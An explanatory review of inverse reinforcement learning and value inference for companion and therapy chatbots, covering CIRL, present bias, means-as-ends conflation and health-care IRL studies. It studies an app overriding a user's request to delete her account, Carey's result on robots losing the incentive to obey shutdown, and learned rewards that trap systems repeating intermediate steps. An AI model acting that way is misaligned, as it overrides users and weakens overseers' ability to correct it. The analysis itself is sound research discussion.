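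For someone as erratic as Ana, "never" has to become something like "less than half the time". In the earlier example of present bias, she chose to chat 80% of the time on the evening itself but only 34% a day ahead, so neither chatting nor calling ranks above the other. If her friend could ring her instead, she would be spared the dialling, which lowers her reward by 1. By the same formula, she would pick his call over dialling more than half the time in both cases (73% on the evening and 58% a day ahead). The app could therefore suggest that he ring, without deciding whether she should chat less.

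The method doesn't show whether leaving is better for Ana. Suppose she blocks the app every Sunday afternoon and unblocks it by Monday night. Bernheim and Rangel allow the analyst to discard choices that other evidence shows to be mistaken, for example because the person misunderstood her options. An analyst who discards Monday's choice will conclude that leaving is better for Ana, and one who discards Sunday's will conclude that staying is better. The analyst can't work out from Ana's choices which one to discard.

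In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016), Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden question whether there is a right answer about what a person values. They criticise the idea that each of us contains a rational agent whose consistent preferences would emerge if our mistakes were removed, and argue that psychology gives us no reason to expect one. A man who takes whichever of cake and fruit is at the front of the counter may have made no error of reasoning. Even with unlimited memory and attention, he might want cake in one case and fruit in the other.

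Ana may likewise be sincere both when she wants company at eleven at night and when she wants to be free of the app on Sunday. An algorithm that models her behaviour as one set of tastes plus a bias will still produce an answer, but that answer may not describe anything real about her.

The objection is weaker when the mistake is about a fact. In an example from *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025), Ben wants tuna and picks up a can of anchovies, believing it contains tuna. Ben himself would call this a mistake as soon as he opened the can. Correcting for the pessimistic Ana's false belief about phone calls is similar. Correcting for present bias is harder to defend, because Ana may know all the facts on both Sunday and Monday.

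Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll and colleagues (2024) go further in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, arguing that preferences are the wrong target. People form preferences from their values and reasons, which are lost when each option is reduced to a number. Some values may also be impossible to compare on a single scale, in which case no reward function could represent them. The researchers propose that AI systems should instead follow standards that suit their social role and that the people affected could agree on.

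One such standard might be that a companion app doesn't try to keep a user who asks to leave. A developer could follow it without knowing Ana's reward function. But companion apps don't have a well-established role like therapists do, so people may disagree about the standards. The app would also have to work out what Ana cares about to know what to talk about, or whether to mention her friend. Role standards could limit what the app does with an inferred reward function, but they can't replace it entirely.

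### Treating means as ends

Choices are hard to interpret even when a person is consistent, because people choose some things for their own sake and others for what they lead to. De Font-Reaulx gives the example of Miriam, who gets a flu vaccination only because she wants to avoid the flu. An IRL algorithm might infer that she finds the vaccination itself rewarding. He argues that IRL recovers a person's overall preferences, not the reward function that produced them.

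He writes the value of an outcome as its intrinsic value plus the difference it makes to everything else the person cares about. Suppose avoiding flu is worth 10 to Miriam, a vaccination cuts her risk from 30% to 10%, and the injection itself is worth −0.5. The vaccination is then worth −0.5 + 0.2 × 10 = 1.5. An assistant that recorded 1.5 as the reward for a vaccination would book her another one next week, and it would assign no value to a nasal spray that worked just as well.

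The charge is too strong for algorithms that model what follows each action, since they separate the reward for an action from the value of the state it leads to. But because of potential shaping, behaviour in a single environment can't show how much belongs to each. The charge fully applies to Ana's 1.39, which came from treating each evening as a separate choice. That number includes everything she expected from a chat or a call, not just how much she enjoys it.

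In the earlier example from *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, a system moves between three states: a start with a reward of 0, a means with a reward of −1, and an end with a large reward, M. At the start, each attempt to move on succeeds with a small probability, ε. At the means, the system can stay or move on to the end, and after the end it goes back to the start.

Let M be 20 and ε be 1/30. A system that always moves on spends an average of 30 steps at the start, one at the means and one at the end, so it earns 19 every 32 steps. Now suppose the learned reward function is right except that it gives the means a reward of M/20 = 1 instead of −1.

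| Policy | Average learned reward per step | Average true reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Always move on | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| Stay at the means | 1.00 | −1.00 |

A system that optimises the learned reward function will stay at the means indefinitely, which is the worst possible policy under the true reward function. This result depends on the slow return from the end. If ε were 1/15, always moving on would earn a learned reward of 1.24 per step, and the same error would do no harm. The conditions in the extended version of *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* imply that an error of this size misleads the system only if ε is below 1/19.

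The paper also defines a *degree of conflation*, β, for a learned reward function that mixes the true reward with the value of each state:

learned reward = (1 − β) × reward + β × value.

Here the value of a state measures how good the future from that state is, compared with the average. With M = 20 and ε = 1/30, any β above about 0.09 keeps the system at the means. Potential shaping also adds value to the reward, but it cancels the bonus when the system stays in the same state, whereas a conflated reward function adds the bonus again at every step.

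The confusion can arise when people compare two short pieces of behaviour and the algorithm assumes that they judge only the rewards within each piece. If they also consider where each piece ends, the algorithm counts a promising ending as a reward in itself. The paper proves that when the pieces are single steps, the learned reward is the value function, so β is 1. In other researchers' experiments with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, an agent trained on a learned reward function climbed to the top of a ladder on the way to a key and stayed there.

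The paper's clinical example is hypothetical. Therapists often treat obsessive compulsive disorder by exposing patients to a trigger and asking them to resist their compulsion, first for perhaps a minute and then for longer. A chatbot trained on comparisons of therapy transcripts might learn to reward each short success. A cured patient stops coming and provides no further reward, so the chatbot would do best by repeating the one-minute exercise forever. A well-intentioned provider would notice and fix this, but the chatbot might then keep repeating another intermediate step. The theorem covers only the three-state example, and it is an open question how often the problem occurs in real systems.

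### Patients' and clinicians' judgements

Asking Ana one question might settle whether she values planning a call or only the call itself. Several research groups have therefore trained therapy chatbots on what people say is important to them, instead of inferring it from what they do.

For *Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy* (2026), Beikzadeh, Asadollah salmanpour and colleagues surveyed 335 people who had experienced a mental health disorder in the previous two years. Of these, 62.7% ranked empathy first among five qualities of therapy. The researchers then trained a small language model on pairs of better and worse replies to posts from mental health forums. One version learned from judgements of empathy alone, while another gave equal weight to empathy and safety. The table shows how often each version beat other models in head-to-head comparisons.

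| Trained on | Win rate on empathy | Win rate on safety |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy only | 93.6% | 47.8% |
| Empathy and safety | 77.6% | 62.6% |

The researchers added safety to the five qualities that patients had ranked, because clinical practice requires it, and chose its weight themselves. A system that optimised only the patients' top priority would have been more empathetic but less safe. A model trained on all six qualities had a safety win rate of 52.3%, compared with 46.8% for the untrained model, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

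GPT-5, rather than real patients, judged the replies in this experiment, playing patients whose profiles came from the survey. Clinicians who compared replies without knowing their source preferred the trained model to the original. But the clinicians' agreement with each other was 0.184 on safety and only 0.048 on which reply was better overall, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A developer who wants to replace users' choices with clinical judgement therefore also has to decide which clinicians to follow.

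In *Preference Learning Unlocks LLMs' Psycho-Counseling Skills*, Zhang, Eack and Chen (2025) started from clinical principles instead of a survey. They worked with professors of social work and psychiatry to define seven qualities of a good reply, including empathy, safety, support for the client's autonomy and sensitivity to how ready the client is to change. GPT-4o scored replies from 20 language models on each quality from 1 to 5, and the researchers averaged the scores. Two therapists who checked 200 pairs of replies agreed with each other on 174 of them.

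Agreement was much higher than among Beikzadeh and colleagues' clinicians, but the task was easier. Zhang and colleagues kept only pairs whose average scores differed by a wide margin, at least 1 point in the training data, so the therapists mostly saw clear cases. Averaging also lets high scores on some qualities offset a low score on another. A reply that scores 1 for safety and 5 for everything else averages 4.4, so the training data would rank it above a reply that scores 3 throughout.

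Their best model beat GPT-4o in 87% of comparisons, with GPT-4o as the judge. When the researchers limited the replies to a similar length, the model's win rate fell to 77%, so some of the advantage came from longer replies. Neither project measured whether anyone's mental health improved.

### When self-report is unreliable

Psychiatrists have long dealt with patients who give wrong accounts of themselves. A patient who faces compulsory detention may play down symptoms, and one who wants a controlled drug may exaggerate distress. Clinicians use *collusion* to mean accepting a patient's unreliable account without checking it, even if the patient is being honest. Tahseen's *When AI Colludes* (2026) applies the term to AI systems that are trained to agree with what people tell them and have no mechanism for checking whether it is reliable.

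Tahseen doesn't recommend disbelieving patients. A clinician tests a patient's account against observation, the usual course of an illness and what relatives or friends report. Ana's words and behaviour could provide a similar check on each other.

Suppose the developer thinks it equally likely that Ana does or doesn't want to leave the app, in the sense of what she would want if informed and calm. People who want to leave often come back anyway, so assume that 70% of them would return every night this week, compared with 90% of people who want to stay. Assume also that 60% of those who want to leave would say so during the week, compared with 20% of the others, and that these remarks don't depend on how often people return. The probability that Ana wants to leave is then

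0.7 × 0.6 / (0.7 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 70%.

Her remark is stronger evidence than seven nights of use because returning is common in both groups. But if her colleagues mock people who use such apps, perhaps 60% of people who want to stay would also say that they want to leave. The remark is then not evidence either way, and the probability falls to 44%. The developer needs to know why people say things as well as what they say. Tahseen thinks clinicians should bring this kind of knowledge to labelling training data.

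*When AI Colludes* is an argument without new data, and Tahseen acknowledges that nobody has shown that involving clinicians makes AI systems safer. Clinicians can also be wrong about what a patient wants, so Tahseen asks for outside audits and for people with experience of mental illness to take part.

### Combining different people's priorities

Patients and clinicians may disagree even when both are well informed. In a study of cholesterol-lowering drugs, patients cared most about avoiding liver damage, followed by how they would take the drug and how often. Doctors ranked those last two the least important of six features. Templin, Song and colleagues (2026) use this example in *Participatory-informed preference optimization (PiPrO)* to argue that averaging everyone's preferences hides a disagreement that people should be able to see and discuss.

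Their method scores each case once from the community's point of view and once from the physicians', then combines the scores:

combined score = α × community score + (1 − α) × physician score.

The algorithm learns the weight α from how often each group endorses its predictions. In a simulation with 10,000 invented cases of whether patients would take their medicine, it gave the community less weight as the community's feedback became noisier, and more weight as the physicians' feedback became more biased. Because α is a single visible number, people can also object to how much weight the system gives them.

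However, the learned weight wasn't the most accurate one. Predictions of the true outcome were best when α was between about 0.4 and 0.6. When only one group's feedback was unreliable, the algorithm often moved α close to 0 or 1, because it was learning to gain endorsement rather than to predict accurately.

This simulation had a true outcome to check against, namely whether a patient would take a drug. No such outcome exists when Ana and her therapist disagree about whether a quiet evening with the app is a good one, so measuring how reliable each of them is can't show how much weight each should have. Participation helps more with the earlier step of deciding which outcomes a companion should promote. Ana and other users could say, for example, that keeping a friend matters more to them than feeling cheerful tonight.

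### Letting the system ask questions

People often can't say exactly what they value until they see examples. In *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2024) built a system that helps people work out their values in conversation. In their first study, 21 people taught the system what they meant by "respectful" behaviour in a simple simulated world where characters pick apples in each other's orchards.

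1. The system shows a few very different examples of behaviour and asks whether each is respectful, and why.
2. It guesses which features the person is relying on, such as whether a character stays in its own orchard, and suggests others to consider.
3. The person corrects the guess and can reconsider the earlier examples.
4. The system asks about an example it is unsure of, and uses all the answers to judge new ones.

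The conversation took 16 minutes on average. The resulting models matched people's later judgements with 68% balanced accuracy, a measure on which guessing scores 50%. A version that used only the answers from the first step, before any reflection, scored 59%. Participants relied on 12 features between them, and only two people used the same set. A conventional model trained on everyone's pooled judgements scored 48%.

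The gain from 59% to 68% may not all come from understanding people better, because the full system also had more answers to learn from. Participants also made their test judgements after the conversation, so the system's predictions would look better if its suggestions had changed what participants meant by "respectful". This hardly matters for apple picking, but if a companion app asked Ana whether she had considered how much she would miss it, the question would partly shape her answer.

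The questions are still an easy way to learn things that Ana's behaviour can't show, such as how much she would enjoy living near her friend. De Font-Reaulx's proposal suggests that it would be useful to ask her why she wants something. If she answered "Because I'd feel close to him", the app would learn that a visit might do as well as a call.

### Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

Standard IRL assumes that the person acts as if nobody were watching. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) argue in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this wastes an opportunity to teach. Someone who makes coffee efficiently while a robot watches teaches it less than she would by showing it where the spare coffee is and explaining what to do if the pot stays on the hotplate too long. The robot also shouldn't adopt her reward function as its own, because it would then want coffee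 for itself instead of wanting to bring her some.

Cooperative IRL (CIRL) is a game between a human, H, and a robot, R:

1. Chance selects a starting state and a parameter θ that determines H's reward function, using probabilities that both players know.
2. H learns θ, but R doesn't.
3. At each step, both players see the current state, choose an action and then see what the other did.
4. Both receive the same reward, which depends on the state, the two actions and θ.
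5. The state changes, and they play again, with later rewards discounted by γ.

Because R's payoff is H's actual reward, R benefits from learning θ and H benefits from teaching it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that at least one of the best pairs of policies depends only on the current state and R's belief, which is the probability R assigns to each possible θ. This makes the best policies much easier to compute than in most games with hidden information, although large problems remain difficult.

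In their main example, H can make two staples, two paperclips or one of each, and R can then make 90 staples, 90 paperclips or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to H and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Suppose θ is 0.49, so H very slightly prefers staples. The table shows what happens if R assumes that H simply makes whatever is worth most to her.

| H makes | Worth to H | R then makes | Worth to H | Total |
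|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.0 | 51.00 |

If H were acting alone, making two staples would be the better choice. But R would infer from them that θ is between 0 and 0.5 and act on the average, 0.25, as if H strongly preferred staples. By making one of each, H gives up 0.02 now and gains 4.1 from what R does next. She should do this whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 and 0.55, whereas someone acting alone would do it only if θ were exactly 0.5. So a person can sometimes teach an IRL algorithm better by departing from the behaviour that IRL usually expects.

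The researchers also tested this in a simulated grid with 500 different reward functions, using an algorithm in place of the human. In "expert" demonstrations, the algorithm went straight to the most rewarding area and stayed there, so the robot learned little about anywhere else. The robot did significantly better after teaching demonstrations, in which the algorithm also visited other rewarding areas. Because no human gave the demonstrations, the experiment doesn't show that people teach this way.

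Ana could teach her app by calling her friend on an evening when she would slightly rather chat with it. If she called on three evenings out of ten instead of two, the standard fit would lower her estimated preference for the app from 1.39 to ln(7/3) ≈ 0.85. A fit that treated the extra call as deliberate teaching could change the estimate much more, but the change would be too large if the call was an ordinary one.

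### When the robot has the wrong model of the human

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues varied how rational the robot assumed the human to be. The robot learned nothing from her actions if it assumed they were random. If it assumed they were perfect, many values of θ predicted the same actions, so she could not signal which value was right. The robot did best when it assumed her actions were somewhat noisy.

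A systematic mistake does more harm. Suppose θ is 0.8, so H much prefers paperclips, but she makes two staples out of habit. She loses 1.2 by doing so. R infers that she likes staples and makes 90 of them, worth 18 to her, when 90 paperclips would have been worth 72. This loss of 54 is 45 times the loss from her own mistake. A companion app that treated Ana's nightly visits as a deliberate expression of her values could likewise plan all her evenings around a bad habit.

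CIRL also assumes that H knows θ and that θ never changes. If Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden are right, Ana may have no fixed θ to know. She may also learn what she wants only by trying things, or the app may change what she wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that their calculation of the best pair of policies treats both players as following an agreed plan, which is unrealistic for people. For example, Ana may stay away for a week to show that the app is too clingy, while the app attributes her absence to a holiday.

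### Who may overrule the user

CIRL gives an app a reason to act on Ana's requests, since they are evidence about what she values. But the same reasoning can lead it to override them. Suppose the app assigns a 90% probability that staying is good for her, with a value of 2, and a 10% probability that it is bad, with a value of −3. Ana asks to delete her account. If the app assumes that people ask for the wrong thing one time in five, the probability that staying is good falls to 69%, and staying still has an expected value of about 0.5, so the app would try to keep her. If it assumed that people ask for the wrong thing one time in twenty, the probability would fall to 32% and it would let her go.

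Modelling Ana's mistakes therefore weakens her power to say no. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018), Ryan Carey shows a related problem, in which errors in a robot's model of the possible reward functions remove its incentive to obey a shutdown instruction. A developer can avoid this by making Ana's right to leave a fixed rule, which the app never weighs against its estimate of what is good for her.

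Similarly, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 in England and Wales presumes that adults can make their own decisions, and an unwise decision isn't enough to show that they can't. Where the law lets clinicians detain or treat someone against their will, it sets conditions and provides ways to challenge the decision. The maker of a companion app has no such authority and earns money if Ana stays.

One response to this conflict of interest is to make companies *fiduciaries*, which have a legal duty of loyalty to the people they serve, as doctors and lawyers do. In *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016), Jack Balkin proposed this for online businesses that hold personal data. Under such a duty, the maker of Ana's app couldn't use her fear of rejection to keep her subscribed. Lina Khan and David Pozen object in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019) that directors also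 owe duties to shareholders, and that a company whose profits depend on holding people's attention can't easily be loyal to both shareholders and users.

A duty of loyalty also doesn't settle who decides. Doctors have to act in their patients' interests, but they still need consent. An app that tried to help Ana by overriding her wishes could be accused of paternalism, even if its estimate of her well-being were accurate. If the estimate were wrong, she would have no way to correct it.

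Giving someone information is less intrusive than overruling them. De Font-Reaulx asks whether an AI should help a person smoke if they value smoking only because they falsely believe it is nearly harmless. The AI could tell them the facts and let them decide. Information wouldn't help Ana much if she already knows how the app affects her evenings and opens it anyway.

She could instead block the app on Sunday and set it so that unblocking takes a day. She can still return on any evening, but she has to decide a day ahead. With the numbers from the earlier example, that would cut the share of evenings on which she picks the app from 80% to 34%. The app can offer this without knowing what is good for her. The delay does let a choice Ana makes while planning limit what she can do when she is lonely at eleven at night, and Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden might ask why the earlier choice should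 take priority. But Ana sets the delay herself, and she can remove it with a day's notice.

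## What has been tried in health care and with companion chatbots

Researchers have fitted reward functions to records of real patients, doctors, game players and chatbots. A reward function inferred from a patient might help a developer serve that patient, but one inferred from a doctor describes what the doctor was trying to achieve, and one inferred from a chatbot describes only the chatbot. In most of these studies, researchers judged a reward function by how well it predicted further behaviour. This is a weak test, since the method that predicted best in Shah and colleagues' simulations learned almost nothing about what people wanted. None of the studies included training a companion or therapy chatbot on a reward function inferred from its users.

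### Patients who miss appointments

In *Eliciting patient preferences and predicting behaviour using Inverse Reinforcement Learning for telehealth*, Snoswell, Snoswell and Ye (2024) studied whether hospital outpatients prefer to see a specialist by video or in person. They used three years of records from an immunology clinic in Brisbane, covering 1,026 courses of care of 1 to 13 appointments each.

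Their MDP has five states: an upcoming video appointment, an upcoming in-person appointment, and three ways of having left the clinic. Patients with an appointment either attend or don't. Clinic experts estimated the transition probabilities, such as a 15% chance of leaving the clinic after attending and a 55% chance after not attending. The researchers set the discount factor to 0.999 and used maximum entropy IRL to fit one reward for each state, limited to between −1 and 1.

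| State | Inferred reward, all patients |
|---|---|
| Discharged | 0.95 |
| Admitted to hospital | −0.63 |
| Video appointment coming up | −0.71 |
| In-person appointment coming up | −0.76 |
| Removed from the clinic's list | −0.98 |

On this reading, patients want to be finished with the clinic and slightly prefer video appointments until then, but patients who needed an interpreter and patients under 30 preferred to come in person.

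However, the clinic, rather than the patients, chose between video and in-person appointments. In the model, the chance of a switch after an attended appointment is only 1 in 1,000. The algorithm therefore had to infer patients' preferences from which appointments they missed. It is as if someone else planned Ana's evenings, and an observer tried to infer whether she prefers the app or her friend from how often she failed to turn up for each.

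The reward also depends on the state alone, so a patient who skips an in-person appointment gets the same −0.76 as one who travels to it. As with Ana's dread of phone calls earlier, the model can't represent someone who values the consultation but dreads the journey.

The fitted model predicts that patients are about 2% more likely to miss a video appointment than an in-person one, even though they supposedly prefer video. Snoswell and colleagues say in their abstract that their results agree with earlier evidence that telehealth reduces missed appointments, but they acknowledge in the discussion that this prediction doesn't match an earlier regression on the same data. The effects in the regression were also much larger, with odds ratios from 0.32 to 4.66, while the IRL figures range from 1.00 to 1.19. They suggest that effects shrink when a model treats patients as planning ahead. Part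 of the gap may also arise because their formula divides probabilities instead of odds, which always gives a figure closer to 1.

Some of the groups were very small. The largest apparent preference for video, a difference of 0.71, came from eight private patients. The reported margin of error on their reward for in-person appointments is zero only because the estimate had hit the lower limit of −1. The researchers advise caution about differences between groups.

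The study includes a check that most IRL work lacks. In a separate survey, people from a similar population chose between hypothetical appointments, and they also tended to prefer video. This evidence doesn't depend on attendance records or the assumptions of the MDP, but it confirms only the direction of a small difference. A survey can also include separate questions about the journey and the consultation, whereas this IRL model can't separate preferences about the two.

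### Users who give up on a health programme

Health apps often try to help people do something unpleasant now for a benefit much later. In *Modeling Mobile Health Users as Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Shin, Swaroop and colleagues (2023) model such a user as someone who plans perfectly, but with a discount factor that is too low or a mistaken belief about her chances. They assume the app already knows which of these problems the user has, and work out what the app should do. They note that Zhou and colleagues used IRL in 2018 to infer users' preferences and set daily step goals, but did not try to change how users planned.

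Suppose Ana injures her shoulder and has to exercise it. Recovery is worth G to her, each session costs her B, and she is δ steps from recovery. She believes that a session moves her one step forward with probability p. If giving up is worth nothing, Shin and colleagues' condition for her to exercise can be written as

G × r^δ / γ > B × (1 − r^δ) / (1 − γ), where r = γp / (1 − γ(1 − p)).

Here r is the average discount for the time it takes to move one step forward. The left side is the value of recovering, and the right side is the cost of all the sessions until then.

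With G = 10 and B = 1, as in the paper, an impatient Ana (γ = 0.1, p = 0.6) exercises only when she is one step from recovery. So does a doubtful Ana, who is more patient but underestimates how well the exercises work (γ = 0.6, p = 0.3). An observer who only saw when they exercised or skipped couldn't tell them apart. The table shows what happens two steps from recovery if the app either convinces each Ana that every session works, perhaps with a chart of her progress, or gets her to think further ahead. Each cell gives the value of recovering, then the burden of the sessions.

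| | No help | Convinced that sessions work (p = 1) | Thinking further ahead (γ = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impatient Ana | 0.39 against 1.11: skips | 1.00 against 1.10: skips | 7.91 against 2.88: exercises |
| Doubtful Ana | 1.61 against 2.26: skips | 6.00 against 1.60: exercises | 5.92 against 4.67: exercises |

The chart helps only the doubtful Ana, so it could be useless if the app's inference about her is wrong. When a user is far from her goal, neither kind of help may be enough, because p and γ can't go above 1. Shin and colleagues find that the app should then make the exercise less of a burden or give her more to lose by quitting, such as a streak of days.

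In later work by some of the same researchers, the app is not given the user's problem in advance. *Reinforcement Learning Interventions on Boundedly Rational Human Agents in Frictionful Tasks* (Nofshin, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) describes an app that estimates the user's rewards, discount factor and chances of progress while it tries to help. The app can raise the discount factor or lower the burden for one step at a time, and it observes how the user responds. Each intervention slightly changes the user's circumstances, so the responses can distinguish between explanations that fit ordinary behaviour equally well.

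They also treat two models of a person as equivalent if the same interventions are best for both. The app therefore only has to avoid errors that would change which intervention it chooses. It doesn't have to find the one true reward function, which, as earlier sections showed, may be impossible.

They tested this on simulated people, with 15 attempts at the task for each. When the simulated people matched the app's model, the app learned what helped them faster than any of the alternatives did, while a standard method with no model of the person needed hundreds of attempts. When the people departed slightly from the model, the app still did best in 9 of 12 tests. With larger departures, it often lost its lead. In the sixth attempt, for example, it scored −24.3 with people who made many random errors, compared with −23.4 for the best alternative. When the app measured the distance to the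 goal badly, it scored −35.8, far below the best alternative's −24.5.

A physiotherapist can measure the strength of a joint, but a companion app has no comparable measure of how close Ana is to no longer being lonely. A monthly questionnaire comes nearest, but it is too infrequent for an app that has to learn from a few dozen interactions.

The designers also write the app's objective by hand. The app gains reward when the user reaches her goal, and loses reward when she quits or when it intervenes. It therefore uses the inferred reward function to predict and change her behaviour, but not to set its own objective. Penalising quitting is reasonable in physiotherapy, where quitting usually means that the treatment has failed. A companion app with the same penalty would count it as a failure if Ana quit because she no longer needed the app. Nofshin and colleagues say that developers should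 use their framework only for people who already have a long-term goal, and that the AI must not change that goal. They also acknowledge that nobody has verified that their model of the user is psychologically accurate.

### Players from two cultural groups

An app could also try to learn what is normal in the community where it operates. Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Culturally-attuned AI*, tested whether IRL can learn a group's habits of helping. They recruited 300 US adults, 190 who described themselves as White and 110 as Latino, to play an online cooking game. Players had 60 seconds to deliver as many onion soups as possible. In the first round, the participant had a short walk to the onions and the other player had a long one. The participant could pass onions to the other player, but this took time away from cooking. Participants didn't know that the other player was a program.

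Latino participants gave away 0.24 onions for each soup they delivered, compared with 0.14 for White participants. The researchers then fitted a reward function to each group, using 2,958 recordings of a player carrying an onion either to their own pot or to the other player. They described each state with eighteen numbers, including the player's position and who was holding an onion, and used a version of maximum entropy IRL in which a small neural network computes the reward.

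The reward function learned from Latino players gave more weight to sharing, relative to cooking, than the one learned from White players. This difference held in six kitchens with different layouts, without further training. That is some evidence that a reward function carries over to new situations, although the researchers measured this by comparing learned rewards, not by watching people play in the new kitchens.

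They also tried a more ambitious transfer, to a new game in which a program decides at each step whether to keep its money or give one unit to a poorer player. They reused two of the learned values. Having the resource oneself was worth 1 for both groups, while the other player having it was worth 0.27 for the Latino group and 0.08 for the White group. The program using the Latino group's values gave more.

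This result is unsurprising, because the researchers themselves specified that an onion in another player's hands corresponds to money in another player's account, and added the penalty for running out of money. Only programs played the donation game, so the study doesn't show whether the two groups of people would differ in the same way. Oliveira and colleagues suggest testing this, and say a mismatch would mean the AI was culturally misaligned.

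The difference between the groups may not be purely cultural. Women made up 78% of the White participants but only 52% of the Latino ones. Gender and political leaning also affected how people played. The gap between the group averages was less than half a standard deviation, so a player's group is a weak predictor of their generosity. An app that guessed Ana's values from her background would often get them wrong.

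Participants who received help in the second round shared significantly more in the third, while those who received none barely changed. The 18 numbers don't include whether anyone has helped the player before. With a reward function built on them, the increase in sharing would have to be interpreted as a change in values, when the player may just believe in returning favours. A companion app could make the same mistake if its record of Ana's behaviour left out how it had treated her.

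### Doctors in intensive care

Yu, Liu and Zhao (2019), in *Inverse reinforcement learning for intelligent mechanical ventilation and sedative dosing*, inferred a reward function from doctors' decisions instead of patients'. Patients on a ventilator need sedation, and doctors have to decide how much to give and when the patient can breathe alone. Taking a patient off the ventilator too early can mean putting the breathing tube back in, and waiting too long raises costs. The data came from 707 hospital admissions in which patients received the sedative propofol. The researchers had excluded patients whose stay didn't end in a successful discharge.

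The state consisted of thirteen measurements, including heart rate, oxygen levels and age, with values filled in for every ten minutes. The eight actions combined ventilation on or off with four levels of sedation. With guidance from clinicians, the researchers designed the reward as a weighted sum of seven terms, such as keeping vital signs in a safe range. IRL only had to find the weight of each term.

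Abbeel and Ng's method of matching feature expectations did not converge. Yu and colleagues attributed this to features such as the length of a patient's stay, which also depends on how many beds are free and on the doctor's habits. They then used Ramachandran and Amir's Bayesian method, which did converge. The table shows how often the resulting policy matched the doctors' actions for patients not used in training.

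| Weights on the seven terms | Both decisions | Ventilation | Sedation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inferred by IRL | 53.9% | 99.7% | 54.2% |
| All equal | 53.5% | 99.6% | 53.9% |
| Three random sets | 14.1% to 23.5% | 34.9% to 45.7% | 39.1% to 54.1% |

The weights inferred by IRL predicted the doctors' decisions far better than random weights, but only 0.4 percentage points better than equal weights. Yu and colleagues interpret the inferred weights, which ranged from 0.02 to 0.28, as the doctors' priorities. But because two such different sets of weights predict the decisions almost equally well, the decisions are poor evidence for either set.

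The largest weight is also hard to interpret. It applies to a term for patients who remain on the ventilator. The paper's text describes this term as a penalty for each additional hour, but the printed formula adds it as a reward. This may be a misprint, but if the formula is right, the fitted weights imply that doctors prefer to keep patients on ventilators.

The researchers tested the weights only against what doctors did. They classed cases as non-expert if the patient failed a test of breathing unaided or needed the tube more than once, because they attributed these problems to wrong decisions. The policy agreed with the doctors' sedation decisions 44.5% of the time in expert cases and 63.4% of the time for patients who needed the tube more than once, so it matched the doctors more often in cases where the researchers thought the doctors had made wrong decisions.

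### What a companion could learn from a therapist

A developer could use the same approach for a companion app by recording what therapists do, such as how often Ana's therapist suggests that she call her friend. Ana's present bias wouldn't distort the inferred reward function, because the recorded choices would be the therapist's. The therapist has also seen many people in Ana's position, and so is closer than Ana to being an expert, like the helicopter pilot in the early IRL experiments.

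But the reward function describes what the therapist was trying to do under the conditions of the job. Therapists end sessions on time because another patient is waiting. An algorithm whose state left out the waiting patient could infer that conversations become bad for people after fifty minutes. It might also learn to recommend whatever a clinic's insurer pays for. Yu and colleagues had this problem when bed shortages and personal habits affected their data.

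The therapist may also know things that the record leaves out, such as how Ana looked when she mentioned her friend. And the therapist's behaviour may not reflect Ana's priorities. None of the 13 measurements in the intensive care study recorded what a patient or their family wanted. The therapy chatbots that learn from clinicians' ratings have the same limitation, but their developers can at least ask a clinician to explain a rating.

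### Auditing three chatbots

IRL can also be used to study a product, when the observed agent is a chatbot. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (Chu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applied it to about 47,000 turns of conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and with Character.AI and Replika, two services on which people talk to artificial companions. The GPT-4.1 conversations came from a study in which 110 people talked weekly for four weeks to the model, which had minimal instructions and a memory of earlier sessions. Users donated the Character.AI and Replika conversations.

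The chatbot is the agent, and the user's latest message is the state. The researchers sorted users' messages into five types: distress with an external cause, distress with an internal cause, requests for help with a personal problem, statements of a significant belief, and everything else. They sorted the chatbot's replies into seven types. One type covers setting a boundary, pushing back, or referring the user elsewhere. The other six are expressing care, giving practical advice, asking follow-up questions, validating feelings, agreeing with a belief, and everything else.

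They estimated from the transcripts how likely each type of message was to follow each type of reply, and then used maximum causal entropy IRL to fit a reward for every combination of message and reply. They calculated each chatbot's policy from these rewards. The table shows how the policies differed when users expressed distress with no outside cause, such as hopelessness or anxiety. The numbers are differences in percentage points, and "unclear" means the 95% interval includes zero.

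| Reply | GPT-4.1 minus Character.AI | GPT-4.1 minus Replika | Character.AI minus Replika |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical advice | +25 | +30 | Unclear |
| Follow-up questions | Unclear | Unclear | −22 |
| Validating feelings | −11 | Unclear | +11 |
| Agreeing with a belief | −5 | Unclear | +7 |
| Everything else | −17 | Unclear | Unclear |

GPT-4.1 mainly gave advice, Replika mostly asked questions, and Character.AI had no dominant kind of reply. When users directly asked for help, all three most often gave practical advice, with no clear differences between them.

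The products may not be the only cause of these differences between sets of conversations. People in a study talk to a chatbot on a schedule, while people who donate conversations choose which ones to share. Character.AI may lack a dominant reply because the analysis averaged over 112 characters, whose settings the researchers couldn't see. More than half of the turns came from 47 Replika conversations, a few of which were extremely long.

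### How reliable the labels are

A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, labelled the turns. On a sample of 300 exchanges, its agreement with two of the researchers was 0.70 and 0.59, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The two researchers' agreement with each other was 0.66, so the model agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other.

Gemini found about 80% of the follow-up questions that the researchers found, but only about a third of the replies that pushed back, set a boundary or referred the user elsewhere, so these replies are probably much more common than reported. When a second language model, Claude Opus 4.8, relabelled a fifth of the conversations, it agreed with Gemini on 86.5% of the users' messages and 75.6% of the replies, and the main results held.

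### Four weeks with GPT-4.1

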